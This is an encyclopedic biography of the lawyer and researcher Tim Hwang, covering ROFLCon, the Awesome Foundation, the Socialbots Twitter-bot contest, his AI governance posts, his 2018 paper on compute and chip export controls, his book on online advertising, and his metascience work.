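# Tim Hwang: his career and public views, from internet culture to AI policy, metascience and law

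## Education and early internet projects, to 2016

Tim Hwang is an American lawyer and researcher who works on AI governance, the laws, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use AI. He graduated from Harvard College in 2008 and from law school at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. In between, he did research at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society and worked for The Barbarian Group, an internet marketing company. He spent seven months at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell before joining the image-sharing site Imgur in March 2014. That September, Data & Society, a research institute in New York, put him in charge of a two-year project on automated systems. By 2017 he was coordinating Google's policy work on AI, and by October 2018 he was directing the Harvard–MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. He later became general counsel of the newsletter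 company Substack and took up metascience, the study of how societies fund, organise and carry out science. In 2026 the staff biography *Tim Hwang* lists him as general counsel and senior fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The foundation has launched a programme called Frontier Legal Defense.

Another Tim Hwang, a Princeton graduate born in 1992, co-founded the policy-data company FiscalNote in 2013. InfluenceWatch's *Awesome Foundation* states that the two are different people. Stanford Law School's *Tim Hwang*, a 2017 speaker's biography, may confuse them when it credits the lawyer with a place on Forbes's "30 Under 30" list for law and policy. The FiscalNote founder was on that list in 2016.

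Hwang studied economics and political science at Harvard and started working at the Berkman Center in his junior year. According to the Forbes profile *The Busiest Man On The Internet* (2014), he grew frustrated there with academics who only theorised about internet culture. He stayed on after graduating, with research interests in online collaboration, internet filtering and the networked public sphere. Hwang also worked closely with the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on cooperation, according to the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's *Tim Hwang explains net memes at the Berkman Center* (2009).

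### ROFLCon

ROFLCon took its name from the online abbreviation for "rolling on the floor laughing". It brought together the people behind internet memes (jokes, pictures and videos that spread as users copy and alter them) and the academics who studied them. The idea came from a gathering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 23 September 2007. Randall Munroe, who draws the online comic xkcd, had used a coded message to invite readers to a park, and hundreds came. Hwang was there with Christina Xu, a fellow student. "Wow, this is a culture in a real sense," he recalled thinking, in a New York Times article quoted in Diana Kimball's *ROFLCon* (2011).

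Xu and Hwang joked about what the rest of the internet would look like in person. They decided the idea was horrifying, but started a blog to announce the event anyway. On 19 October Jay Maynard, famous online as "Tron Guy" for his glowing skintight suit, agreed to come. More guests signed on, and on 30 October Hwang emailed friends for help. Kimball was among those who answered. She describes a team of students booking flights, designing programmes and, in March 2008, moving the event to MIT for more room. In The Harvard Crimson's *Conference Celebrates Internet Pop Culture*, Hwang said that Harvard College could not fit the 500 people who had registered, and that its rules would have prevented recording. Almost 100 guests spoke on 25 and 26 April. One organiser, Carrie Andersen, admitted that the team had struggled to define the event, and settled on "edutainment".

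A year later, Hwang returned to the same material in a lunchtime talk at the Berkman Center, *The LOLCat-hedral and the Bizarre* (Hwang, 2009), whose title is a pun on Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. He asked whether internet culture is "fundamentally random" or whether some pattern links funny cat pictures, the singer Rick Astley and the masked pranksters of Anonymous. He proposed studying the "ecosystem of hardware and software" that supports the jokes and using it to anticipate trends in web celebrity. The approach implies that the web's hardware and software influence what becomes popular on it.

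ROFLCon II, held on 30 April and 1 May 2010, offered some evidence both for and against the possibility of a science of memes. About 950 people registered, and 66 of the 78 featured guests had created memes. When asked how they had done it, most credited luck, according to *As memes go mainstream, lols* (2010), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. A reviewer for HiLobrow (2010) thought the audience was eager to reproduce and sell the effect, but had no hope of doing so because memes "defy automation". The radio producer Benjamen Walker, reporting for WNYC Studios, concluded from what he heard there about data mining that a science of memes was a matter of time. Zuckerman's half of the keynote was closer to Hwang's approach than either of these views. He worried that Chinese and American memes were diverging because their makers used different video sites.

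The Crimson puts Hwang in the class of 2008, and Zuckerman (2010), in *ROFLCon from weird to wide*, describes him as an internet researcher and Berkman affiliate. The Tech's reporter, who called Hwang and Xu Harvard undergraduates, and InfluenceWatch, which says Hwang was a student in 2009, are both wrong about Hwang.

Money was the other subject in 2010. The researcher danah boyd, who shared the keynote, spoke of a "national weirdness crisis" in which "memes immediately become a commercial". By the third event, on 4 and 5 May 2012, ROFLCon itself drew the same complaint. *I can has Internet?*, a review in The Tech, described marketing trinkets in the conference bag and said that ROFLCon needed to die. The printed programme announced a hiatus, and the conference has not been held since. Hwang gave Forbes a similar reason for stopping, saying that he had found himself on the phone with a celebrity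 cat's agent and "It just didn't seem fun anymore."

### The Awesome Foundation

On 5 June 2009 Hwang published *The Awesome Foundation Seeks Awesome Trustees*, a one-page call for ten people who would each give away $100 a month (Hwang, 2009). Anyone, anywhere, could send in a short application. The ten "micro-trustees" would meet monthly with cash or a chequebook, pick one project together and give it $1,000. The winner would keep all intellectual property and only had to give a five-minute account of the results at a monthly party in Boston. Hwang took his financial model from that party, whose $500 cost two people had been splitting out of their own pockets.

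He argued for the scheme by criticizing ordinary grants, which he said took months, required long forms and reports, and made applicants hide their real motives in a "boring, stuffy cloak" of academic or artistic significance. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A quirky, tiny grass-roots effort backs only 'Awesome' projects*, he also argued that legal structures and overheads make very small grants uneconomic for a conventional foundation, so small ideas go unfunded. He said in the same article that the scheme had started as a joke.

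Erhardt Graeff (2009) writes in *The Awesome Foundation* that he was one of the ten who answered, and that the group began work in July 2009. The first grant paid for a 33-foot hammock in a Boston park. Other groups copied the format as independent chapters. These had reached the West Coast by April 2010 and numbered about three dozen by 2012, when the Boston trustees were reading more than 50 applications a month. One chapter, Awesome Food, focused on a subject instead of a city. Forbes counted 94 chapters in 19 countries by 2014, with more than $1 million given away. Hwang devised the scheme and recruited the first trustees, but Xu did much of the later building. She led the Institute on Higher Awesome Studies, a legal entity that could deal with larger organisations, and it won $244,000 from the Knight Foundation to start new chapters.

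An interviewer in Xconomy's *Awesome Foundation, Spreading Awesomeness Across the Universe, Expands to West Coast* (2010) objected that a dozen friends picking their favourite applicants sounded more like a social club than serious philanthropy. The grants lend this some support, since they paid for a cannon that shoots cotton candy, but an Australian chapter also helped to build a toilet outside a school in Sierra Leone. The cost of being a trustee is a harder problem. Xu acknowledged that $1,200 a year was a barrier in poorer cities, and in Detroit the Knight money paid for the grants, so the scheme there depended on the kind of institution it had set out to do without.

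### The Web Ecology Project and the Twitter bots

Hwang's biography for the 2009 Berkman talk mentions a research group he was organising to track the "environmental health" of the social web. The Web Ecology Project started in June 2009, and he was directing it by 2011. In *Web Ecology Project*, Graeff (2009) describes how it changed from a for-profit venture into a loose network of researchers, who gathered Twitter posts in bulk and looked for structure in them. For example, they studied how users mourned Michael Jackson and discussed elections abroad.

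The Web Ecology Project studied the disputed Iranian election of June 2009, an obvious subject because journalists were crediting Twitter with an important part in the protests. *The Iranian Election on Twitter* (2009) covers 2,024,166 tweets that about 480,000 users posted between 7 and 26 June. Of those users, 59.3% tweeted about the election only once, while the most active tenth wrote 65.5% of the tweets. One tweet in four repeated someone else's. These counts include anyone, anywhere, who tweeted about Iran, so they don't show how much the protesters in Tehran relied on Twitter. Graeff (2009) found almost the same concentration in the group's study of Afghanistan's election that August, *Afghanistan and its Election on Twitter*, in which the most active tenth of 29,642 users wrote 65% of 111,741 tweets.

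In early 2011 the group moved from counting conversations to interfering with them by running Socialbots, a contest to build automated Twitter accounts that real people would befriend and answer. Hwang told Mary Staub (2011), in *Experiments show how good they are at creating human interaction on Net*, that the aim was to see whether bots could have a "statistically significant and reliable effect" on how people connect and talk online. The bots targeted 500 active users. Hwang explained on On the Media's *Twitter Bots* that the organisers chose them by starting with a hundred people who loved talking about cats, then adding friends, and friends of friends, at random.

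*Socialbots*, a 2012 magazine article by Hwang, Pearce and Nanis with contributions from several bot builders, describes the rules. Three teams had two weeks to write their code. The bots then ran for two weeks without human help, except for one day in the middle when the teams could change the software. A team's lead bot earned one point for each target who followed it and three for each tweet in which a target mentioned it. If Twitter shut the bot down after spam reports, the team lost 15 points but could continue with another bot.

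| Place | Targets who followed | Mentions by targets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| Second | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| Third | 119 | 17 | 170 |

The winning bot, James M. Titus, had fewer followers than the bot that came last, but it provoked more replies. Its makers, two New Zealanders writing under pseudonyms, gave it a blog of cat photographs and had it ask people random questions, then respond hours later with stock phrases such as "right on baby!" The other teams built more cautious and realistic bots. One of them also launched an account to warn the targets that James was behaving like a machine. This backfired because people then asked James about it, and every question scored three points. Hwang concluded that people find a bot more human when it talks a lot, but three teams and one network of cat lovers are thin evidence for a general rule. The contest also didn't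 compare bots with people, so its scores cannot support the opening claim of Staub's article that robots are better than humans at getting people to interact online.

The most obvious ethical objection is that the 500 targets never agreed to take part. Staub notes that they did not know they were talking to bots, and under the rules a team whose bot was banned for spam lost 15 points but could continue. Hwang and his colleagues conceded that software posing as human raises questions of deception, and that bots able to connect communities could also divide them or spread misinformation. They defended the research by arguing that bots could be put to good use, such as correcting false rumours and encouraging people to vote, and that it was valuable to discuss the technology openly. On the radio, Hwang imagined bots as "social scaffolding" that would introduce people to one another and then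 switch off. He also warned that anyone who could fake a trend on Twitter might be able to manipulate the news.

Forbes reported that Pacific Social Architecting, where Hwang was chief scientist, later spun out a company that charged hedge funds and retailers up to six figures for market research in which bots polled people without their knowledge. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest held by the US military's research agency to detect "influence bots" before they gained a following. Hwang is one of the paper's 21 authors.

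### Law school and the Forbes profile

While working for The Barbarian Group, Hwang secretly applied to Berkeley's law school, and for six months he did his job from California without telling his employers he was a student. He wanted to become a lawyer to automate legal work. "I saw myself as being undercover at law school," he told Victor Li, in *Seeing the possibilities of automation*. At Davis Polk he tested software that did parts of a junior associate's job, then left to set up Robot, Robot & Hwang, whose two senior partners were imaginary computers. Forbes described the firm as a joke and not real. Li reported that it had not formally launched but was already representing clients on intellectual property and incorporation. Hwang expected law firms to eventually automate most routine work and leave complex matters to people.

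The Forbes profile of May 2014 presented these projects as a single story. In it, Xu remarks that Hwang used faceless organisations to hide that he was working alone. This fits the imaginary law partners better than ROFLCon or the Awesome Foundation, where she and many others did the work. Hwang gave a simpler account of his aims in a 2018 conversation with Deena Chalabi in *A Guide to Infrastructures*. He recalled inventing a Bay Area Infrastructure Observatory because a nuclear power plant gave tours only to organisations. The tours continued, and some people who came for a fun day out later got involved in local politics. He said he was most pleased by responses from people who "thought this was a joke" and then found it "extremely deep".

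### Intelligence and Autonomy

Hwang's first sustained work on AI policy began in September 2014, when Data & Society (2014) announced Intelligence and Autonomy, a project he would lead with two years of funding from the MacArthur Foundation. The project studied "intelligent systems", automated systems that make judgments from data and exercise control in place of human managers. It treated trading software, weapons and medical tools as cases of one phenomenon, and examined when such systems call for new legal rights and which of their problems suit technical standards better than law. The first-year plan included simulation exercises for policymakers and historical case studies of regulation. Hwang and the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish also interviewed people in the AI industry about the social problems they faced and the solutions they had worked out. They turned the interviews into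 the booklet *An AI Pattern Language* in September 2016.

Hwang singled out one of the project's ideas to Chalabi, the "moral crumple zone". As a machine takes over more of a task, its human operator has less control but still takes the blame when something goes wrong. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In October 2016 the project turned to workers already managed by software. In *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work*, Rosenblat and Hwang (2016) objected that forecasts of job losses from automation, such as a well-known estimate that 47% of American jobs were susceptible, treated each occupation as the same everywhere. Alex Rosenblat had interviewed and ridden with around fifty Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States and Canada. Rosenblat and Hwang concluded that driving for Uber was "a different job in different places", even though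 the app was nearly identical. In Montreal, where Uber was illegal, drivers hid their phones from taxi drivers and inspectors, and some felt loyal to the company, which paid their fines. In New York, where Uber was legal and popular, repeated fare cuts had soured many drivers on it.

About fifty conversations across nine areas cannot show how common either attitude was, and the study calls its fieldwork preliminary. A forecaster could also reply that differences in working conditions do not change the number of threatened jobs. The study has stronger evidence about the companies' conduct, which is on the public record. When Austin required fingerprint checks of drivers, Uber and Lyft spent a reported $8.6 million on a campaign against the rule, lost the vote and left the city. Uber stayed in New York and Houston under similar requirements. Nearby San Antonio made the check optional, and Uber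 changed its app there to show passengers whether their driver had passed one.

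## AI policy posts and the case for governing AI through chips, 2016–2020

### Google

Hwang went from Intelligence and Autonomy to Google, where he was global public policy lead on AI and machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples. According to a speaker biography from SHRM, a human-resources association, he developed the company's messaging on AI and led its outreach to governments on security, safety, bias and fairness. His Stanford Law School biography also lists virtual reality as part of his role.

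Hwang described the job in a June 2017 Y Combinator podcast, *At the Intersection of AI, Governments, and Google*. His main example was a conflict between fairness and privacy. A company can try to correct a biased system by collecting more varied data, but it then holds a lot of information about minorities. His team consulted people who had already worked on discrimination and privacy, and tried to get data scientists talking to them. They got little help from the research field. One machine-learning researcher had told him that they could not in good faith advise a graduate student to work on fairness, because others in the field did not consider it a serious problem.

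Hwang said most governments were still asking what the technology was, and not yet what to do about it. He disliked talk of AI as a meteor about to strike the economy, and preferred to ask which technical capabilities would affect which kinds of work. For instance, a firm might decide against automating its door security if an intruder could fool the camera by holding up a photograph. When the interviewer asked whether Google's information was guiding the conversation, Hwang replied that the company was only one part of a larger picture that included an ageing workforce and falling labour participation. That is a fair point about the economy, but it doesn't settle how much a company influences the officials it briefs.

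### The Harvard–MIT initiative

By April 2018, when he returned to Y Combinator's podcast for the episode *A.I. Policy and Public Perception*, Hwang was directing the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. This self-described "hybrid research effort and philanthropic fund" was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which was called the Berkman Center when he was a student. Its subjects were AI in public administration and criminal justice, the quality of online information, and how people interact with autonomous machines.

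Omidyar Network's launch announcement, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), put the fund at $27 million. Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022) gives a total of $26 million. Its donor list omits Pallotta, which accounts for the difference.

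That evaluation, commissioned by the initiative's fiscal manager, describes a steering committee of 18 people, six of them with votes, which hired Hwang to coordinate the choice of projects and oversee all grants. The founders wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal procedure. Hwang had made a similar case for the Awesome Foundation, which involved far smaller sums. Of about $23.3 million awarded, $14.5 million went to the two host institutions. Another $8.1 million funded 29 "network grants" to recipients drawn from the contacts of Hwang and the two hosts. Only the remaining $750,000, for seven projects on AI and the news, was awarded through an open call.

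Choosing grantees through contacts was fast, but it favoured organisations that the hosts already knew. Etulain and colleagues found that academic institutions received 80% of the money and that only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States. They also list two $400,000 grants for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating media manipulation. One went to the University of Texas at Austin and the other to Hwang.

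Several grants had visible results. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, received $750,000 before it had published anything and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. A grant of $166,714 helped turn a small workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning into a stand-alone annual conference. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts received $500,000, hired a policy lawyer, and campaigned successfully for local bans on government use of face surveillance. About a quarter of grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. But the evaluators relied mostly on what grantees told them, and only eight of 37 answered the survey.

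### The "ethical AI" criticism

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to keep governments from restricting or banning technologies, and that universities lent the effort their credibility. According to the article, the companies preferred voluntary principles or required technical adjustments that would barely affect profits. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, and left the group in August 2019 after its head, Joichi Ito, admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

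Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded and the Media Lab joined. In 2018 the Partnership's staff drafted advice to California on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such software outright, and objected that the draft treated the software as a technical problem that better data could solve. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed that the Partnership had watered down their advice, but stayed.

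The case against the Harvard–MIT fund itself is more circumstantial. The Intercept notes that the fund's first director, whom it does not name, had been Google's policy lead for AI, and that Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored the fairness conference. Most of the fund's money came from two technology investors: Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, and Pierre Omidyar, who also funded The Intercept.

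Ito did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, but the initiative's leaders later told Etulain and colleagues that they had intended the fund as a counterweight to industry. The ACLU grant best supports their account, because it paid for a campaign to ban a technology, and Ochigame had accused the field of avoiding laws of that kind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another grantee, helped to win a New York law that makes the police disclose their surveillance tools. But the four advocacy groups together received about 5% of the money. The grants therefore suggest that the fund was not simply built to prevent regulation, though they are compatible with Ochigame's complaint that most well-funded academic work favoured adjusting technologies over restricting them.

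### The 2018 paper on compute

While directing the initiative, Hwang wrote a paper on compute, the processing power used to build and run AI systems. Most of the initiative's grantees ignored the subject. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) objected that writers on AI policy mentioned compute only to remark on how much it had grown. A 2016 White House report, for example, listed more powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress. Hwang argued that chip design and the location of chipmakers also affect who can use and govern AI.

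He began with the difference between training, in which a developer builds a model from data, and inference, in which the finished model is run on new data. Both involve huge numbers of identical calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, handle these well because they divide the work among many cores at once. More specialised chips can be faster and use less power, but they cost more and are harder to adapt to new tasks. In 2018 these specialised chips suited inference better than training, which needed more precise arithmetic and faster access to memory.

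Hwang concluded that training would stay in a few data centres, whose owners could afford the power and equipment, while cheap low-power chips would let phones, cameras and cars run inference themselves. He saw benefits and risks in this. A phone could sort its owner's photographs without sending them to a company, but a camera could also recognise faces in places with no good internet connection. People with harmful aims would no longer need a cloud service whose operator might notice and stop them. If a manufacturer had built a biased or insecure model into a chip, fixing it might require replacing the hardware. He therefore expected regulators to put more duties on developers before release, when a model was still in one place.

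Nvidia, which had 72.8% of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, designed its chips in California and paid foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 59% of the foundry market in 2016, and its nearest rival had 11%. It was hard for new companies to compete because a single advanced plant could cost $20 billion. About three-quarters of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China.

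Hwang argued that a government trying to hold back a rival would find the other ingredients of AI difficult to control, because researchers published their methods openly, anyone could download the main programming tools, and more people were learning to use them every year. It would therefore turn to the few companies and large, immovable factories that produced the chips. The United States had long required licences to export high-performance computers to certain countries, and in 2015 it restricted sales of advanced processors to Chinese sites connected with the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. China planned to put $100–150 billion into its own chip industry. Hwang predicted that rivalry over AI would largely be rivalry over the chip supply chain.

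He then argued that compute would become more important, because three lines of research allowed it to stand in for other resources:

- In simulation, a robot arm practises on virtual objects, so nobody has to record millions of attempts with real ones.
- In self-play, a system generates its own experience by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level at chess, shogi and Go in this way, without records of human games.
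- In meta-learning, software searches for a good design for a learning system, a job that scarce and expensive specialists had done by hand. This can also reduce the amount of data needed.

Simulation fails if the virtual world is unrealistic, and Hwang doubted that anyone could simulate group behaviour or an ecosystem as accurately as a robot's surroundings. Self-play works only for problems that can be represented as a competition between two agents. He therefore expected automation to advance unevenly, with robotics, financial markets, advertising auctions and military drones among the early cases. He also expected large technology companies to benefit most. A company with enough compute could simulate farm machinery and enter that market without the years of valuable records that an existing manufacturer might own.

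Hwang therefore concluded that hardware was "more centralized, more able to be monitored", and less able to escape regulation than software and data. Governments could influence it through export controls (limits on selling or sending a technology abroad), support for domestic manufacturers, and standards for the chips in consumer products. But he warned that methods that learn from fewer examples, or carry knowledge from one task to another, might reduce the need for compute, and that restrictions on chips would encourage people to develop such methods.

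### How the argument has held up

Training has stayed in large data centres, as Hwang expected, but inference has spread less than he predicted. Phones and cars now run many small models, but the models behind the leading chatbots are too large for them and run in data centres. Developers can correct or withdraw these models centrally, so faults built into hardware have been a smaller problem than he feared.

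His forecast about export controls was better. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. The rules also cover chips that foreign foundries make with American technology, which gives Washington some control over production in Taiwan. In August 2022 Congress had approved about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, the sort of industrial policy that Hwang had recommended. But his paper barely covers the companies that build chipmaking machines, although the later controls depend heavily on them. It describes Aixtron, a German company that builds such machines, simply as a "semiconductor manufacturer".

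None of this proves that the paper influenced policy. Governments had restricted computer exports for decades, and Hwang drew on that history in an early attempt to explain why the same approach might suit machine learning. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, makes a fuller case. Miles Brundage, a co-author, had appeared with Hwang on the 2018 podcast. The 2024 paper argues that compute is a good target for policy because large quantities are detectable, governments can exclude people from it, regulators can measure it, and few companies supply it. Hwang had already made the points about detection and the small number of suppliers. Measurement is the most useful addition, because it allows a law to apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues also warn that careless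 controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, a danger that Hwang's paper hardly considers.

Smuggling has tested the claim that hardware is hard to hide. American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. In a case the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million. Chips are easier to track than files, but they are small and valuable enough to be worth smuggling. The prosecutions don't show how many chips were smuggled undetected, which matters because training a leading model takes many thousands of them.

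Falling costs are a more serious problem for chip controls. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The price per million tokens (words or parts of words) fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This is close to what Hwang warned about. If an ability that needs a restricted data centre this year runs on ordinary hardware a few years later, chip controls can delay its spread but can't prevent it. Stanford's figures measure the cost of using models, though, not training them. The newest abilities still need enormous amounts of compute, so controls can matter most at the frontier.

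In January 2025 the US government extended export controls to AI models. Its AI diffusion rule required a licence to send the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Hwang had assumed that software would be much harder to control than chips. That remains true of open-weight models, which the rule exempted, because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. But a company can keep a closed model on its own guarded servers, where a government can regulate it more easily. Hwang, who later opposed government overreach in AI, did not discuss this possibility in his paper.

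### Georgetown

Hwang continued this work as a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which lists his subjects as the geopolitics of compute and the future of media manipulation. He published two reports on related questions in 2020.

*Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* asks how democracies can compete with authoritarian states, which may find it easier to collect data and impose new technology on their citizens. Hwang proposed a "terrain strategy" in which the United States would direct research towards methods that make those advantages matter less, such as systems that learn from little data or protect privacy, rather than simply spend more on AI. The proposal builds on his 2018 argument, since a country with good access to chips gains when compute can replace data. But if research spreads as freely as Hwang said in the same paper,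 authoritarian states can adopt the new methods too, and the strategy works only if democracies benefit more from them.

*Deepfakes: A Grounded Threat Assessment* examines realistic fake video, images and sound made with machine learning. Hwang predicted that crude deepfakes would become easier to produce but that detection software could keep most of them in check. He thought the greater long-term danger would come from skilled groups making fakes for a particular purpose, although the need for data, time and secrecy would limit them.

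A case from 2025 supports only part of this forecast. In July the Associated Press reported that someone had used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. An official called the attempts unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Imitating a senior politician had become easy, as Hwang expected. But the impostor used Signal, a messaging service whose encryption prevents the company from reading messages or screening them with detection software, so the recipients had to judge for themselves.

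## Company lawyer, critic of online advertising and writer on metascience

### Subprime Attention Crisis

While a fellow at Georgetown, Hwang published *Subprime Attention Crisis* (October 2020), a short book on programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of online advertising space. He argued that this market was a bubble, like the American mortgage market before 2008, and that its collapse would damage much of the free internet. In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he traced the collection of personal data, the "like" button and free services such as Google Search back to advertising (Pennington, 2023).

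Advertisers at first bought online space much as they bought magazine space, by agreeing a price with the website's owner. Pixel Envy's *Wired Reviews ‘Subprime Attention Crisis’* quotes the journalist Gilad Edelman, who dates the first such sale to 1994 and says that humans are now "barely involved". In a programmatic (automated) sale, when someone opens a page, the website's software sends an exchange a description of the space and the visitor. The exchange forwards this to programs that bid on advertisers' behalf, and the winning advertisement loads with the rest of the page, usually within a fraction of a second.

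Hwang's comparison of online advertising with mortgages begins with standardisation, according to Roblog's review, *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2021). Banks turned individual home loans into uniform securities that investors could trade without examining each house. The advertising industry has also agreed on standard formats and on what counts as a view. Under a common rule, an ordinary display advertisement is "viewable" if half of it stays on the screen for one second.

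Standard units are easy to trade, but they can hide poor quality. In *Subprime Attention Crisis Review*, the blogger aritang highlights Hwang's point that publishers often don't know which network delivers which advertisements to their readers. Google and Facebook also sell premium space in private markets. The share of people who click on a banner has fallen from about 40% in the early days to under 1%. That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because an advertisement can influence someone who never clicks on it. Better evidence comes from Procter & Gamble, which cut more than $100 million of digital advertising in one quarter of 2017 and reported little effect on its business.

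The third part of the comparison is the middlemen's conflict of interest. Before 2008, rating agencies took fees from the banks whose securities they graded. As AdExchanger's *Is Programmatic a Bubble?* explains, Hwang saw a similar conflict in advertising, where agencies and technology companies earn money when advertisers keep spending and so have little reason to make the market easier to inspect. Intermediaries can take up to 70% of what an advertiser pays, according to a review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

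Hwang proposed a "controlled demolition", in which independent research would expose the market's weaknesses and let it shrink gradually. McHale (2021), in *Subprime Attention Crisis by Tim Hwang*, notes that this would require a new American agency. He asks whether every country would need its own, or whether Americans would get better rules while companies exploited everyone else.

### The advertising market since 2020

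The mortgage comparison is weakest on how a crash would spread. Banks held mortgage securities for years and borrowed against them, so falling house prices caused losses at one institution after another. Advertising space has no resale value once the page has loaded. If advertisers decide that it is worth less, websites and platforms lose income, but banks hold no stock of old advertisements that could lose value.

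Jotwell's reviewer objected that a bubble can last much longer than it should. Barker made a similar point in *Subprime Attention Crisis* four years after the book, when the industry still seemed to be "going strong". The companies' revenue figures support them. Google's advertising revenue rose from $37.1 billion in the third quarter of 2020, just before the book came out, to $74.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, advertising revenue at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, rose from $21.2 billion to $50.1 billion. American consumer prices rose by only about a quarter, so inflation explains only a small part of the growth.

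Economists have also found evidence that targeting works. In 2022 Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of whom had worked at Meta, published large experiments on its advertising. They estimated that without data from other websites and apps, the median cost of gaining a customer would rise from about $44 to about $60. Honigberg, in *The Fragility of Digital Advertising and the Future of the Attention Economy*, accepts that very large campaigns can benefit from targeting, but considers them exceptions. The Meta experiments covered a wide range of advertisers, which makes that view harder to defend.

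Hwang's criticism applies better to advertising on independent websites. Google's revenue from placing advertisements on other companies' sites and apps fell from $31.7 billion in 2021 to $30.4 billion in 2024, while its search business grew. A 2023 study by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that only 36 cents of each dollar entering the automated buying system reached consumers as effective advertising. In April 2025 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two of the markets that connect publishers with advertisers.

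These findings support what Hwang wrote about waste and self-interested middlemen, but they don't show that the whole market is about to collapse. Advertisers can know that part of their budget is wasted and keep spending if the rest brings in enough sales. A review of the 2026 Italian edition, TVREV's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*, describes the book as a product of a much earlier age, before AI changed the media business.

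### Substack and the Institute for Progress

Hwang has also been general counsel and vice president of operations at Substack, according to his Tech Policy Press biography. Substack's main business avoids some of the problems he found in advertising. Writers sell subscriptions to their readers and the company takes 10%, so readers decide whether a newsletter is worth the price.

By June 2023 he was writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. His biography there lists a response to the military research agency DARPA on how it could shape emerging technologies, and *Progress Deferred*, a February 2024 report on how science funding could help discoveries like those behind mRNA vaccines reach patients sooner. He later returned to technology and industrial policy for IFP, with an introduction to a collection on AI in August 2025 and a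 plan for securing America's supply of rare earths that October.

Much of this work belongs to metascience, which ranges from checking whether published findings can be repeated to testing new ways of awarding grants. IFP's *Metascience 101*, a nine-episode podcast series, introduces the field to beginners. IFP recorded the conversations in 2023 and released them in 2024 through Hwang's newsletter and podcast, both called Macroscience. Hwang was the publishing partner, and others led the discussions, which covered whether science is slowing down, new kinds of research organisation, how to run experiments on funding, and the tension between speed and safety.

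In the first episode, IFP's co-founder Caleb Watney gave American science a B minus. The economist Heidi Williams explained that governments pay for research because a company that makes a discovery often can't keep enough of the benefit to cover its costs, so private firms do too little of it. She also described how funding shapes what scientists study. Applicants to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can wait 18 months for any money, and some medical researchers have to raise almost all of their own salaries.

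### Macroscience

Macroscience is Hwang's name for treating science as a whole system that policymakers can measure and steer, as macroeconomics treats an economy. A finance ministry can watch figures such as growth, prices and unemployment, then change taxes or spending, without knowing how every shop works. Similarly, a government would monitor the condition of whole fields of research, then adjust its funding and rules in response.

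Hwang discussed the idea with the researcher Ben Reinhardt in Idea Machines' *MACROSCIENCE with Tim Hwang* (2023). They began with historical simulations. Hwang wanted to run a weekend re-creation of the Cuban missile crisis in which the Soviet team could secretly decide at the start whether it had put any weapons in Cuba, so the Americans would face the uncertainty that hindsight removes. Reinhardt compared this to a class in which the historian Ada Palmer's students act out a papal election. The students can change who fights whom, but there is always a war. Macroscience similarly depends on the claim that the research system produces some results no matter who takes part.

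The conversation then turned to "macro-metrics", figures that might show the health of a field or of science as a whole. It covered the "metabolism of science", a phrase that suggests measuring how quickly researchers adopt new ideas and abandon old ones, and "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for new companies and products driving out established ones.

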